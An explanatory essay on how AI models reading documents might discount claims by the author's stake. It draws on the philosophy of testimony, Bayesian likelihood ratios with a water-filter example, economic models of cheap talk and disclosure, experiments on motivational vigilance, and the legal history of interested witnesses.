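# Teaching AI readers to discount evidence by the author's stake in the conclusion

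## What does it mean to treat a claim as testimony?

Language models read documents on people's behalf, and many of those documents come from authors who gain if readers believe them. Suppose a manufacturer writes on its web page that its water filter removes 99% of the lead in tap water. A model asked which filter to buy may repeat that figure as fact. But the page only establishes that the manufacturer makes this claim. To judge whether it is true, a reader also needs to know what the manufacturer measured, in what water and after how many litres, and whether it reported the result honestly.

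To treat a claim as testimony is to distinguish the fact that the author made it from whether it is true, and to infer its truth only as far as there is reason to trust the author. Testimony is a claim offered on the author's word, which the reader cannot check directly. An argument whose steps the reader can check is different, because its conclusion rests on its premises. An AI reader is a language model that reads documents in order to answer a question, advise someone or act, for instance by placing an order. A stake is what an author gains or loses if readers accept the conclusion: usually money, but also reputation, power or the success of a cause. An author with a stake is an interested party. The discount is the reduction in a claim's evidential weight due to the author's stake, and its proper size depends on how much less often interested parties' claims turn out to be true than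 other authors' claims.

A reader can discount a claim and still accept that the speaker made it. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) point out in *Epistemic Vigilance*, a survey of how people guard against misinformation, that a hearer who disbelieves a statement still learns something about the speaker. A shopper who doubts the manufacturer's 99% figure still knows what the manufacturer wants buyers to think. An AI reader that answers "the manufacturer reports 99%" has therefore said something true, but the shopper still needs to know how much to believe the figure.

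### Incompetence and motive

A speaker may be mistaken, or may have a reason to say something false. Hume considered both possibilities in *Of Miracles* (1748). If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more likely that this person should "deceive or be deceived" or that the event had happened. Sperber and colleagues turn these possibilities into two conditions for a reliable informant. She must be competent, meaning that she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it with this audience.

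A speaker can easily meet one condition but not another. A chemist who designed the filter and holds shares in the company knows better than almost anyone what it removes, but has a reason to overstate it. A neighbour who owns no shares and has never tested any water has no reason to mislead anybody, but doesn't know what the filter removes. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gives a case of incompetence with no apparent motive to mislead. You are resting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car, and you believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is blindfolded.

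More expertise doesn't lessen the chemist's motive. It may make the problem worse, because an expert knows which test conditions make the product look good. An AI reader that ranked sources by expertise alone would rank the chemist highest.

Motive can also distort testimony when nobody is lying. Goldman stresses that interests can bias a sincere opinion, and gives the example of a witness whom defence lawyers repeatedly hire for the same kind of lawsuit. Her future work depends on strong testimony today, and she may believe all of it. The chemist, too, may honestly trust a figure that came from a generous test. A reader that looks only for deceit will therefore miss much of a stake's influence.

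### A stake in one claim and a source's general reliability

Source reliability is how often a source is right in general. It is easy to confuse with having no stake in the conclusion. Sperber and colleagues separate the two with the example of Joan, who is a good guide to Japanese prints but a worse one when she has a print of her own to sell, even though she knows just as much about them.

*Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells a case from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. Wilma has known Fred for years as a highly reliable speaker. He tells her that Barney has spent the day at a stonecutters' conference, but he is making it up because he has ulterior motives for getting her to believe it. He has never done this before, so nothing in his record would have warned her.

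Testimony can also gain weight when the speaker has no stake in the conclusion. Reid (1785), in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*, held that a person's testimony has weight "independent of his moral character" when we can see no motive to falsify, and even more when the person has a motive not to. For example, a habitual liar will probably give you correct directions to the station if he has nothing to gain from misleading you.

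People often decide whether to trust a particular claim from their general impression of the speaker. According to Sperber and colleagues, they do this because forming a general impression takes less effort than fitting trust to the topic, the audience and the circumstances. They cite an experiment in which Willis and Todorov showed people photographs of faces, some for only a tenth of a second. Judgements of trustworthiness made at that speed correlated at 0.73 with judgements made without a time limit, slightly higher than the figure for attractiveness. This is evidence that people form such impressions quickly, but it doesn't show whether the impressions are right.

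The distinction between reliability and stake determines what an experiment on AI readers measures. Telling a model that a source has often been wrong tests its response to reliability, whereas telling it that the author sells the product tests its response to a stake. A model could do well on the first test and still ignore the author's stake entirely.

### Does a hearer need reasons to believe?

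Philosophers have argued for centuries about what entitles us to believe what others tell us, but none of them proposes doing without testimony. In a 1992 passage quoted in an older edition of the Stanford entry, Tony Coady lists things that most of us have never verified for ourselves, including the geography of the world and the great distance of the stars. Philosophers disagree about whether we need positive reasons to trust a speaker or may believe what we are told unless we have reasons to doubt it.

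Hume argued that we believe witnesses only because we have found that reports usually match the facts, so the weight of a report should vary with our experience of that kind of report. His grounds for suspicion include witnesses who contradict one another, witnesses of doubtful character, and witnesses who "have an interest in what they affirm". He understood interest broadly. His examples include a believer who spreads a miracle story he knows to be false for the sake of a holy cause, and villagers who pass on gossip about marriages for the pleasure of being first with the news. He also saw that a stake can favour honesty, since one of the things he thought would make witnesses to a miracle credible was a reputation they would lose if caught in a falsehood.

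Hume's successors, called reductionists, hold that the justification for believing testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a hearer needs positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to consider the testimony reliable, and must have no undefeated evidence that it is false or unlikely to be true. One version requires reasons to trust testimony in general. It runs into a circle, since I would need Bill's word to confirm Alice's and somebody else's to confirm Bill's. Elizabeth Fricker defends the other version, which requires reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. In *Against Gullibility* (1994), she argues against the idea that a hearer may believe an arbitrary speaker simply because he has asserted something, without assessing whether he is likely to be right. The usual objections to her side are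 that small children could then learn nothing from their parents, and that a traveller who asks a stranger for directions would have no right to believe the answer.

Reid, by contrast, thought that people are naturally disposed to speak the truth and to believe what they hear. Antoni Diller notes in *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* that Reid took the second disposition to be unlimited in children, and that adults learn to resist it. Coady and other modern non-reductionists hold that hearers also have a right to believe what a speaker says unless they have a defeater, which is knowledge indicating that the claim is false or unlikely to be true. The standard objection is that this rule permits gullibility, since it seems to let a reader believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website as long as the reader knows nothing against him.

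Jennifer Lackey's middle position places requirements on both the hearer and the speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the hearer needs some independent reasons, but only enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable.

Fricker's reader needs a reason to trust the filter company's claim about its own filter. A certificate from an independent laboratory might provide one, but the general observation that people mostly tell the truth does not, because it was not based on firms describing their own products. Coady's reader starts with a right to believe the claim. The company's sales motive may defeat that right, and a further fact, such as heavy fines for false advertising, may restore it. For Lackey, the company's stake weakens the reader's reasons for belief, and if it has actually distorted the figure, the belief is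 unjustified even when the reader had no way to know.

So the camps disagree less about a speaker with a known stake than their slogans suggest, since Reid himself tells us to consider a witness's motives. They still differ in that the vocabulary of rights and defeaters suggests all-or-nothing acceptance, whereas Hume's rule that belief should be proportioned to the evidence suits a discount, which comes in degrees. They disagree more about a speaker the reader knows nothing about, a common situation for an AI reader because product reviews do not always disclose who paid for them. A model built on Reid's default would accept such a review until it found a sign of payment, while one built on Fricker's rule would first look for a reason to trust the reviewer.

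### Epistemic vigilance

In the early 1990s the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues seemed to find that people believe a statement first and check it afterwards. They showed participants statements about the meaning of supposed Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false, and distracted some participants while the signal appeared. The distracted participants later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues doubt that this reveals a general habit, because it didn't matter to the participants whether a statement about Hopi was false. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment in 2005 with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

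They propose that people have mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, which is the capacity to judge whether a speaker is competent and honest before believing what is said. They hold that vigilance is compatible with trust and opposed only to blind trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where we go among strangers without fear partly because everyone keeps half an eye on everyone else. They see the chief danger in speakers' motives, because a hearer wants true information while a speaker wants to produce an effect, and the words that best produce it need not be true. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, adds that speakers are honest largely because of this vigilance. If he is right, readers who stop discounting deceive themselves and also make exaggeration less risky for every author who writes for them.

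Motivational vigilance is the part of this capacity that tracks a speaker's intentions and incentives. Oktar and colleagues tested it on adults in the United States in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025). In one scenario, someone who had done a lot of research recommended a credit card. The amount of research stayed fixed, while the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and would receive a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants believed the recommendation less as the bonus grew, but the effect was weaker for advisers who they thought cared about them. When the adviser and listener shared the pay-off, a larger incentive instead raised trust. Readers therefore have reason to discount a claim for the author's stake only when what benefits the author may not benefit them.

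A reader can also be too vigilant. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, applies a distinction from signal detection to people checking the output of AI systems, and it also applies to a model checking documents. Sensitivity is how well a reader tells sound claims from unsound ones. The criterion is how much suspicion it takes before the reader withholds trust. A model that lowered its criterion without improving its sensitivity would believe fewer sales claims, both true and false, and this blanket distrust can look like good judgement.

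### Choosing between experts

Vigilance is hardest for a reader who does not know the subject. Goldman asks how a novice with no reliable opinions in a field can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, credentials and third-party assessments of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

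An expert's interests are one clue among several, and Goldman values them partly because they are often easy to discover. If a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, he is entitled to trust the second more. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Interests are less helpful as a clue when both experts have something to gain, and a bias shared by a whole profession is hard for an outsider to see because the colleagues who might expose it have it too.

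Goldman's remarks on the other clues also bear on the filter. People who repeat an opinion add no evidence, however many they are, if they are just as likely to repeat it when it is false as when it is true. If fifty retailers copy the 99% figure from the manufacturer's page, an AI reader has fifty documents but only one piece of testimony. Goldman thinks track records may be the best clue of all, since a claim that only experts can judge today may become one that anybody can check later. His example is an eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130, which anyone there will be able to confirm on the day. But a track record measures general reliability, so it would not have counted against Fred, whose record was excellent.

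### Where AI readers meet interested claims

An AI reader comes across such claims in three places. The first is its training documents, the huge body of text it learns from before anyone uses it. These include sales pages, press releases and campaign literature as well as textbooks, and the model can repeat a claim from them years later without its author's name.

A model also reads pages that it retrieves while working on a question. The site's address or the text itself often shows who wrote the page, and the model can look for a second source that isn't selling anything.

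The third is what users tell the model. A landlord who wants help with a letter describes the tenant's behaviour, or a founder who asks whether a business plan is sound supplies the sales forecast. These users have a stake in what the model concludes, and they are also the people it is meant to help. Often the model has only their account, and can't compare it with a rival expert's or check the user's track record.

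## How much should an author's stake lower the weight of a claim?

An AI reader often has nothing to go on but the word of someone with a stake. It can still work out how far that word should move its estimate by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

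odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the author would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the author would make it if it were false. If the ratio is 1, the author was equally likely to make the claim either way, and the reader's estimate should not change. A stake usually moves the ratio towards 1, because it raises the probability that the author would make the claim if it were false.

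### A tester and a seller

Suppose that 30% of the water filters on the market remove lead properly. An independent tester says "it works" of 80% of the good filters and 10% of the bad ones, so the tester's claim has a likelihood ratio of 8. It raises the odds that a filter is good from about 0.43 (0.30/0.70) to 3.43, which is a probability of 0.77. A seller says "it works" of 98% of the good filters and 85% of the bad ones, so her claim has a ratio of only 1.15 and raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.33. These figures are only illustrative.

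| Statement | Probability if the filter works | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it works, starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester: "it works" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Seller: "it works" | 0.98 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.33 |
| Tester: "it doesn't work" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Seller: "it doesn't work" | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The seller praises good filters even more reliably than the tester does, but she also praises most of the bad ones, so her praise is very weak evidence. It still raises the probability that a filter is good slightly above 0.30, the figure for filters in general. Discounting her claim completely means returning to 0.30, not zero. A reader would need some reason to think that sellers make this claim more often about bad filters than about good ones before treating a sales pitch as a sign that the filter fails.

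If the same seller admits that the filter doesn't work, the probability that it works falls to 0.05, lower than it would after a negative verdict from the tester. Sellers so rarely say this about a good filter that the reader should give the admission a lot of weight. Courts' rules on statements against interest rest on the same idea. A reader that discounted everything a seller said by the same amount would give the admission too little weight.

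The right discount depends on how often authors with a given stake make the claim when it is false, which depends on the risk of getting caught as well as on the profit. Suppose heavy fines for false advertising lead sellers to claim success for only 30% of bad filters. The likelihood ratio of their claim then rises to 3.3 and the probability that it is true rises to 0.58, so the claim deserves a smaller discount even though the sellers earn as much from each sale as before.

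Often the reader doesn't know whether the author has a stake. Suppose a review was equally likely, before anyone read it, to come from the tester or the seller, and it turns out to be favourable. Averaging their probabilities of praising the filter gives 0.89 if it works and 0.475 if it doesn't, a ratio of 1.9, so the reader should put the probability that it works at 0.45. That is well below 0.55, the midpoint between 0.77 for a tester and 0.33 for a seller, because the praise raises the chance that the seller wrote the review from 50% to 74%.

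### True results that the seller has chosen

A seller can also mislead readers by choosing which true results to report. The reader then does the same arithmetic, but estimates how likely the seller was to have such a result to show.

Suppose a laboratory plans a single test of the filter. The test has 80% power, so it comes out positive 80% of the time when the filter works, and it has a false-positive rate of 5%. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises the probability that the filter works from 0.30 to 0.87. Now suppose the company runs five such tests and publishes a positive one. If the filter works, the chance of at least one positive result in five is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%. If it doesn't, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The ratio is now 4.4 and the probability 0.65. With twenty tests, a useless filter has a 64% chance of passing at least one, so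 the ratio drops to 1.6 and the probability to 0.40.

The published report could be identical in all three cases, and a reader that checked every figure in it would find no mistake. The reader needs to know how many tests the company ran, which the report may well leave out.

Learning how the other four tests turned out could change the picture again. A working filter should pass four tests out of five on average, so exactly one success in five is very unlikely if the filter works. If the reader discovered that the other four had failed, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.03, and the probability would fall to roughly 0.01. A result that looked like strong evidence for the filter would turn out to belong to a series that was strong evidence against it. (All these figures assume that the tests are independent. If all five shared a faulty meter, the extra tests would tell the reader less.)

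### Ten reviews, one paymaster

Independence matters just as much when the evidence comes from people. Suppose each of ten reviewers has an 80% chance of praising a filter that works and a 40% chance of praising one that doesn't. One favourable review has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the reviewers judge separately and all ten are favourable, their ratios multiply to 1,024, which raises the probability that the filter works from 0.30 to above 0.99. But a reader can multiply the ratios only if, once we know whether the filter works, one review doesn't help predict the next. Retailers who copy the manufacturer's figure fail this condition completely, so each copy has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence.

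Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) models a reader who does not know whether a source is reliable. The source's answer either tracks the truth or is unrelated to it, and the reader has to judge both the source and the claim from the same reports. We can model the ten reviewers the same way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company has paid all of them, in which case they all praise the filter whatever they found.

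Ten favourable reviews out of ten now have a probability of 0.29 if the filter works and 0.20 if it doesn't. The ratio is 1.4, so the probability that the filter works rises only to 0.38. This is weaker evidence than a single favourable review, which has a ratio of 1.6. The ratio climbs to 2.4 at the third favourable review and then declines, because a long run of honest reviews is seldom unanimous, even for a good filter. After ten out of ten, the reader should think it 89% likely that the company paid.

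One bad review among the ten would show that the company had paid nobody, because paid reviewers in this example never criticise. The nine favourable reviews would then count in full, and the probability would rise to 0.99. A company that understood this would have one of its paid reviewers complain about something, which would make the inference unreliable.

### What a biased adviser can credibly say

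Authors adapt to their readers. If readers subtract ten points from every figure a seller gives, the seller can add ten points. Economists use game theory to work out where these adjustments stop. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own strategy alone.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender can send any message without direct penalty and the receiver cannot check it, which economists call cheap talk. They proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

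In the most widely used version of their model, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to take an action that matches the number, while the sender wants the action to be higher than the number by a fixed amount b, the bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal. For example, if the number is the share of lead that a filter removes, an adviser with a bias of 1/20 wants customers to act as if the share were five percentage points higher than it is.

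Customers cannot rely on exact figures from this adviser. If they took his figures at face value, he would add five points, and once they had learned to subtract five, he would add ten. They can still trust broad ratings, because a rating one step too high would make them think better of the filter than he wants. He can say "poor" for filters that remove less than about 13% of the lead, "fair" for those between 13% and 47%, and "good" for the rest. Customers who hear "fair" act on the middle of that range, 30%, and those who hear "good" act on 73%. If the filter removes 47%, the adviser would like them to act on 52%, which is about 22 points from either figure. He prefers "fair" for a slightly worse filter and "good" for a slightly better one, so he has no reason to misuse either word.

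Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, derives the general limit from this point of indifference. Neighbouring ranges must differ in length by 4b. If there are N ranges and their lengths add up to 1, the shortest has length 1/N − 2b(N−1). That length has to be positive, which means that

2N(N−1)b < 1.

With a bias of 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can use at most three distinguishable messages. With a bias of 1/10, he can use two. Once the bias reaches 1/4, he cannot sustain even two, so nothing he says is informative and every message has a likelihood ratio of 1. Below 1/4, the formula gives only the most he can convey. Dean notes that there is always also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender talks at random and the receiver ignores him.

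The result holds only if there is a limit to how much the sender wants to exaggerate. An adviser who wanted every customer to think as highly as possible of every filter would always choose the most flattering word, so customers would learn nothing from it. Advertising slogans are often closer to this case.

The limit also assumes that the receiver knows the bias and that messages arrive exactly as the sender wrote them. Blume, Board and Kawamura showed in *Noisy talk* (2007) that a little noise can loosen the limit. If random errors sometimes replace the sender's message, a low report may be a mistake, so the receiver reacts to it less strongly and acts closer to what the sender wanted. With a bias of 1/10, an error rate of 1 in 126 allows three ranges instead of two, and the receiver does slightly better on average despite the errors. Noise can also make communication possible when the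 bias is between 1/4 and 1/2.

Cheap talk models also assume that lying carries no penalty. Blume and colleagues describe work by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani on senders who are penalized for lying or face some credulous receivers. In these models, the sender's messages can fully reveal the truth if the true value has no upper limit. Exaggerated claims can still be informative if readers know how much exaggeration to expect.

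### What silence reveals

Many commercial claims are not cheap talk, because a buyer can check them or the law punishes false ones. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models of cheap talk from models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analysed a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and whose commission rises with the quantity the buyer purchases. He can conceal any of the data but cannot misreport it. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision, provided she responds sensibly to whatever he reports.

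Suppose every filter has a certified grade from 1 to 10, and each maker decides whether to print it on the box. If nobody printed grades, buyers would treat every filter as average, so the makers of grade 10 filters would print theirs. Buyers would then know that an unmarked filter was a 9 at best, so the makers of grade 9 filters would print theirs too. This continues down the scale until only the makers of grade 1 filters stay silent, so a buyer who sees no grade should assume a 1.

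Milgrom's own proof is shorter. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the full data would. If she reasons correctly, her opinions are right on average, and since they are never too low, they can't be too high either. She applies the same reasoning to vague claims, so when the salesman tells her that his product "meets or exceeds" a standard, she may infer that it doesn't exceed it by much.

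All this requires the buyer to know what the salesman has information about. As Milgrom points out, she can then in effect verify the statement that he has reported everything. In practice, a small manufacturer may publish no lead test because it never ran one. A buyer who can't tell whether it ran the test should lower her estimate, but not all the way to the worst grade, so makers of mediocre filters can withhold their results and pass for makers that never tested. Disclosure must also be cheap, or the makers of good filters may not bother. And the buyer's purchases must respond to every improvement in her opinion. If she only decides whether to buy, and would buy an average filter anyway, the salesman gains nothing by telling her more.

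Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only k of the salesman's N results. In one equilibrium, he shows her the k best, and she assumes that the others are no better than the worst one she has seen. With the company's five tests, a buyer who asks for only the best result sees a success, and the likelihood ratio is 4.4. If she asks for the two best and both are successes, the ratio is 44. If the second is a failure, she can infer that the other three failed too, and the ratio is 0.03. Asking for one more result may tell her far more than studying the first one closely, though she still has to know that there were five.

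### When rivals bring out the truth

A reader who can't tell what a seller is hiding might ask a competitor. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, when the decision maker can verify that information. They found that she may not need competition if she reasons strategically and knows both what there is to find out and what the parties want, because her scepticism is then enough to make a single party disclose. If she lacks that knowledge or sophistication, competition is not generally enough. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove her need for knowledge and sophistication.

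According to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of this work, full disclosure requires that, whatever the truth is, somebody wants it known. Suppose two companies sell filters to the same customers. If either company's filter lets lead through, the other company wants customers to know. A customer who accepts all the verified evidence she is shown, and never wonders what is missing, will then learn about both filters.

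If two companies' water filters shed the same plastic into the water, neither company wants customers to hear about it. Hearing from eight more manufacturers that use the same plastic would not help, but hearing from a company that sells bottled water might. An AI reader that searches for a second opinion should look for an author who would gain from exposing the particular flaw. That author must also have evidence the reader can check, because a bottled-water company that merely asserts that filters are dangerous is another interested party making an unsupported claim.

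### Reasoning backwards from a recommendation

These economic models describe where two strategic parties end up, but a reader with a single recommendation needs a way to turn what it knows about the speaker's motives into a probability. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) provided one in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* and tested it on 77 people. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* developed it further and tested it in the larger experiments with referral bonuses.

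The model begins with what the speaker wants:

R_joint(a) = λ·R_L(a) + (1 − λ)·R_S(a)

Here a is an action the listener might take, such as signing up for a credit card. R_L is its value to the listener and R_S its value to the speaker. The speaker tries to maximise a mixture of the two, and λ measures her benevolence, from 0 if she cares only about her bonus to 1 if she cares only about the listener.

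The next equation describes how she chooses her words:

P_S(u) ∝ exp{β · Σ R_joint(a) · π(a | u)}

For each utterance u, the speaker takes every action open to the listener and multiplies how much she would like it by π(a | u), the probability that a naive listener would take it after hearing u. She adds up the results and tends to choose the utterance with the highest total. The number β sets how consistently she does so. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".

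The real listener is not naive, and reasons backwards from what the speaker said:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) · P(R_S) · P(R_L) · P(λ)

The listener again uses Bayes' rule. He considers each combination of how good the card is, how much the speaker gains and how benevolent she is. He multiplies how plausible each combination was beforehand by how likely it would have made her to say what she did. Adding up over her possible motives gives him a probability that the card is good.

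A simplified example connects this to the likelihood ratios for the filter. An adviser recommends one of two cards, and the customer takes whichever she names. The ordinary card is worth 0.5 to him. The new card is worth either 1 or 0, and only she knows which. β is 10, the value Oktar and colleagues used in their simulations. If λ is 0.5 and there is no bonus, her recommendation of the new card has a likelihood ratio of about 12. If the new card pays her a bonus worth 1, the ratio falls to 1.1. For a much more benevolent adviser, with λ at 0.9, the same bonus reduces the ratio from 90 to 34, so her advice remains strong evidence. A purely selfish adviser's recommendation has a ratio of 1 with or without the bonus, and the listener in the 2024 simulations likewise ignored a purely selfish speaker.

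Oktar and colleagues call the effect of the bonus "explaining away", and compare it to seeing water on a window and then finding that a sprinkler was on. The sprinkler accounts for the water, so we have less reason to think it rained, even if the sprinkler runs regardless of the weather. Similarly, a large bonus accounts for the recommendation, which is then weaker evidence that the card is good. The same reasoning applies to a defendant's claim of innocence, since he benefits from an acquittal whether or not he is guilty, while a neutral eyewitness has little to gain either way.

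What benefits the speaker sometimes benefits the listener too. The later paper adds an equation for this:

P(R_L = 1 | R_S = x) = (1 − ρ)·0.5 + ρ·x

Rewards here range from 0 to 1, and ρ measures how closely the speaker's and listener's rewards move together. When ρ is 0, the listener has even odds of gaining whether or not the speaker gains. When ρ is 1, they gain or lose together. For negative values, a mirrored formula ties one person's gain to the other's loss.

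### How well the model fits human judgments

In the first of the two larger experiments, 626 adults each judged sixteen recommendations about a credit card, a house or a medicine. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how attractive each incentive was, and the researchers fed these ratings into the model. Its average predictions correlated with the participants' average judgments at 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for medicines. The correlation for individual participants averaged 0.60.

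A much cruder rule, subtracting the incentive from the adviser's benevolence, explained 31.9% of the variation in judgments, against 31.7% for the model. The rule also scored better on AIC, a measure of fit that penalises complexity, because it had no adjustable parameters and the model had three. The first experiment therefore can't show that people reason as the equations describe, although the model better predicted how the effect of a bonus shrinks as the adviser becomes more benevolent.

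The second experiment, with 555 people, separated the two by linking the pay-offs. The adviser and the customer split the card bonus equally, the houses with high commissions also sold at steep discounts, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. Larger incentives raised trust here, and the model's correlation with the participants' average judgments was 0.96 in all three settings. The subtraction rule correlated negatively with those judgments (−0.59, −0.21 and −0.49). A rule that added the incentive would have fitted these data but not those of the first experiment. The paper acknowledges that people may switch between simple rules to suit the situation. Even so, they do not automatically discount every paid recommendation.

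In the second experiment, the researchers excluded 83 people who had not understood that the pay-offs were linked. The result therefore describes people who understood the incentives after an explanation, and advertisements seldom provide one.

Both experiments measured responses to a stake rather than to a source's general reliability, since the advisers differed in their incentives and their relationship to the participant and had no track record. But the recommendations were fictional, so nobody could check whether the participants had discounted them by the right amount. Participants' beliefs about the card were consistent with their beliefs about the adviser, but someone who is wrong about whether a neighbour would mislead them for $100 can follow all the equations and still reach the wrong conclusion. The paper suggests that this may contribute to political polarisation. If each side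 thinks that the other's speakers are selfish, the two sides will draw different conclusions from the same testimony.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the model as a benchmark for language models in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* An AI reader could match that benchmark perfectly and still be badly calibrated if it misjudged how benevolent companies are.

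The speaker in these equations also expects a naive listener, unlike Sobel and Crawford's sender, who would anticipate the reader's discount. A company that expects sceptical readers may try to make its claim about lead more believable by admitting that its filter is slow. A reader that relied on this model could give such an admission more weight than it deserves.

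## How do courts and auditors weigh evidence from interested parties?

Courts and auditors dealt with interested parties long before economists modelled them. They rarely know how often a given kind of witness or company tells the truth, so they rely on rules about whom to hear, what evidence to exclude and what further evidence to require, rather than on likelihood ratios.

### When a stake barred a witness

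For centuries, English courts refused to hear testimony from people with a stake in the case. According to the history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ferguson v. Georgia* (1961), judges seem to have barred parties from testifying in their own civil cases by the end of the sixteenth century, and in the seventeenth they extended the bar to anyone else with an interest in the result. The main justification came to be that such testimony might be untrustworthy. Criminal defendants, who often have the most to lose, could not give sworn evidence either.

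The rule defined a stake narrowly. In an 1842 debate in the House of Lords, the Lord Chancellor pointed out that a witness with a direct interest of one shilling could not testify. But if an old landowner went to court over his estate, his only son could testify for him, although the son was almost certain to inherit land worth £20,000 or £30,000 a year. Affection did not count as an interest either, so fathers could testify for sons and brothers for sisters.

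Parliament had already tried removing a witness's stake instead of excluding the witness. The *Civil Procedure Act, 1833*, in the Irish Statute Book, let people testify if their only interest was that the verdict might later serve as evidence in a case of their own. The condition was that the verdict could not then be used for or against them.

In *Rationale of judicial evidence, specially applied to English practice* (1827), the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that courts should exclude evidence only when the delay and expense of obtaining it would probably outweigh its value. He did not think a witness's interest was a reason to exclude him, and in *The Works, Volume VI* (1843) he called exclusion a "false security against deception". He proposed other safeguards, including a code of instructions on how to weigh evidence and a record of the cases in which courts had accepted suspicious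 testimony.

The reformers argued mainly that people with a stake in a dispute are often the people who know what happened. Suppose a tradesman and a customer agree on a price with nobody else present, and later disagree about what it was. If neither may testify, the court has to decide without hearing from anyone who was there.

### From exclusion to weighing

The UK Parliament's *Evidence Act 1843* ended the bar on testimony from interested witnesses who were not parties to the case. Its preamble described the existing law as an obstacle to the search for truth and left the people deciding the case to judge how far to believe each witness. But the parties still could not testify. Lord Campbell had defended that exception in the 1842 debate, drawing on his experience as an arbitrator. He told the House that he had sometimes questioned the parties and had always regretted it, because people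 swearing for themselves too often said whatever suited them.

Lord Brougham answered this objection in 1851, when he introduced a bill to let parties testify. He told the House of Lords that a party willing to lie could already persuade someone else to lie for him, and that a friend or employee might feel less shame about it. He argued that a party was also easier to catch, because he knew the whole affair and had to answer questions about all of it in front of an opponent ready to contradict him, while a coached witness could keep to one small part. Judges also already decided many matters on written statements that parties had sworn in private, with a lawyer's help and without cross-examination.

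Brougham could also point to the new county courts, which had been hearing testimony from the parties for four years, in more than 1.8 million cases. A law reform society had asked the courts' judges about the practice. Of the 46 who replied, one thought it harmful and two opposed extending it to all courts. The replies are good evidence that judges found the practice workable, but weaker evidence that they believed the right people, since a judge fooled by a liar would usually never find out.

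Brougham's Act passed that year and let the parties testify in nearly all civil cases. Criminal defendants in England could not generally testify until 1898, partly because opponents feared that a right to testify would become pressure to testify. In the United States, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, Michigan seems to have been the first state to admit interested witnesses who were not parties, in 1846. Connecticut admitted parties in 1849, and Maine admitted criminal defendants generally in 1864. A later Maine statute on civil cases states the new principle that an interest does not excuse or exclude a witness, but the other side may show it to affect his credibility.

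These laws left the decision to the jury instead of a rule, but none of them specified how much less to believe an interested witness. No court measured whether jurors applied a calibrated discount.

### Bias as a reason to doubt a witness

Lawyers call an attack on a witness's credibility impeachment. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in US federal courts, contain no rule on impeachment for bias, so the Supreme Court had to decide in *United States v. Abel* (1984) whether it was still allowed. Lawyers still cite *Abel* more than any other case on the point.

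At John Abel's trial for bank robbery, an accomplice named Ehle testified against him. A defence witness, Mills, then told the jury that Ehle had admitted in prison that he planned to accuse Abel falsely in return for lenient treatment. The prosecution recalled Ehle, who said that he, Mills and Abel all belonged to a secret prison gang whose members had sworn to lie for one another. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* argued that an oath to commit perjury is stronger evidence of bias than merely belonging to the same group.

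The Court agreed that the jury could hear about the gang. *§ 22.04 Bias Impeachment*, a chapter on the law of evidence, quotes the Court's explanation that proof of bias is "almost always relevant" because jurors have to judge how accurate and truthful the testimony is. The Court's definition of bias covers fear, liking, dislike and self-interest, and includes slanting one's testimony without realising it. Mills's testimony stayed in the case, and the jury had to choose between two witnesses, knowing the possible motive each had to lie.

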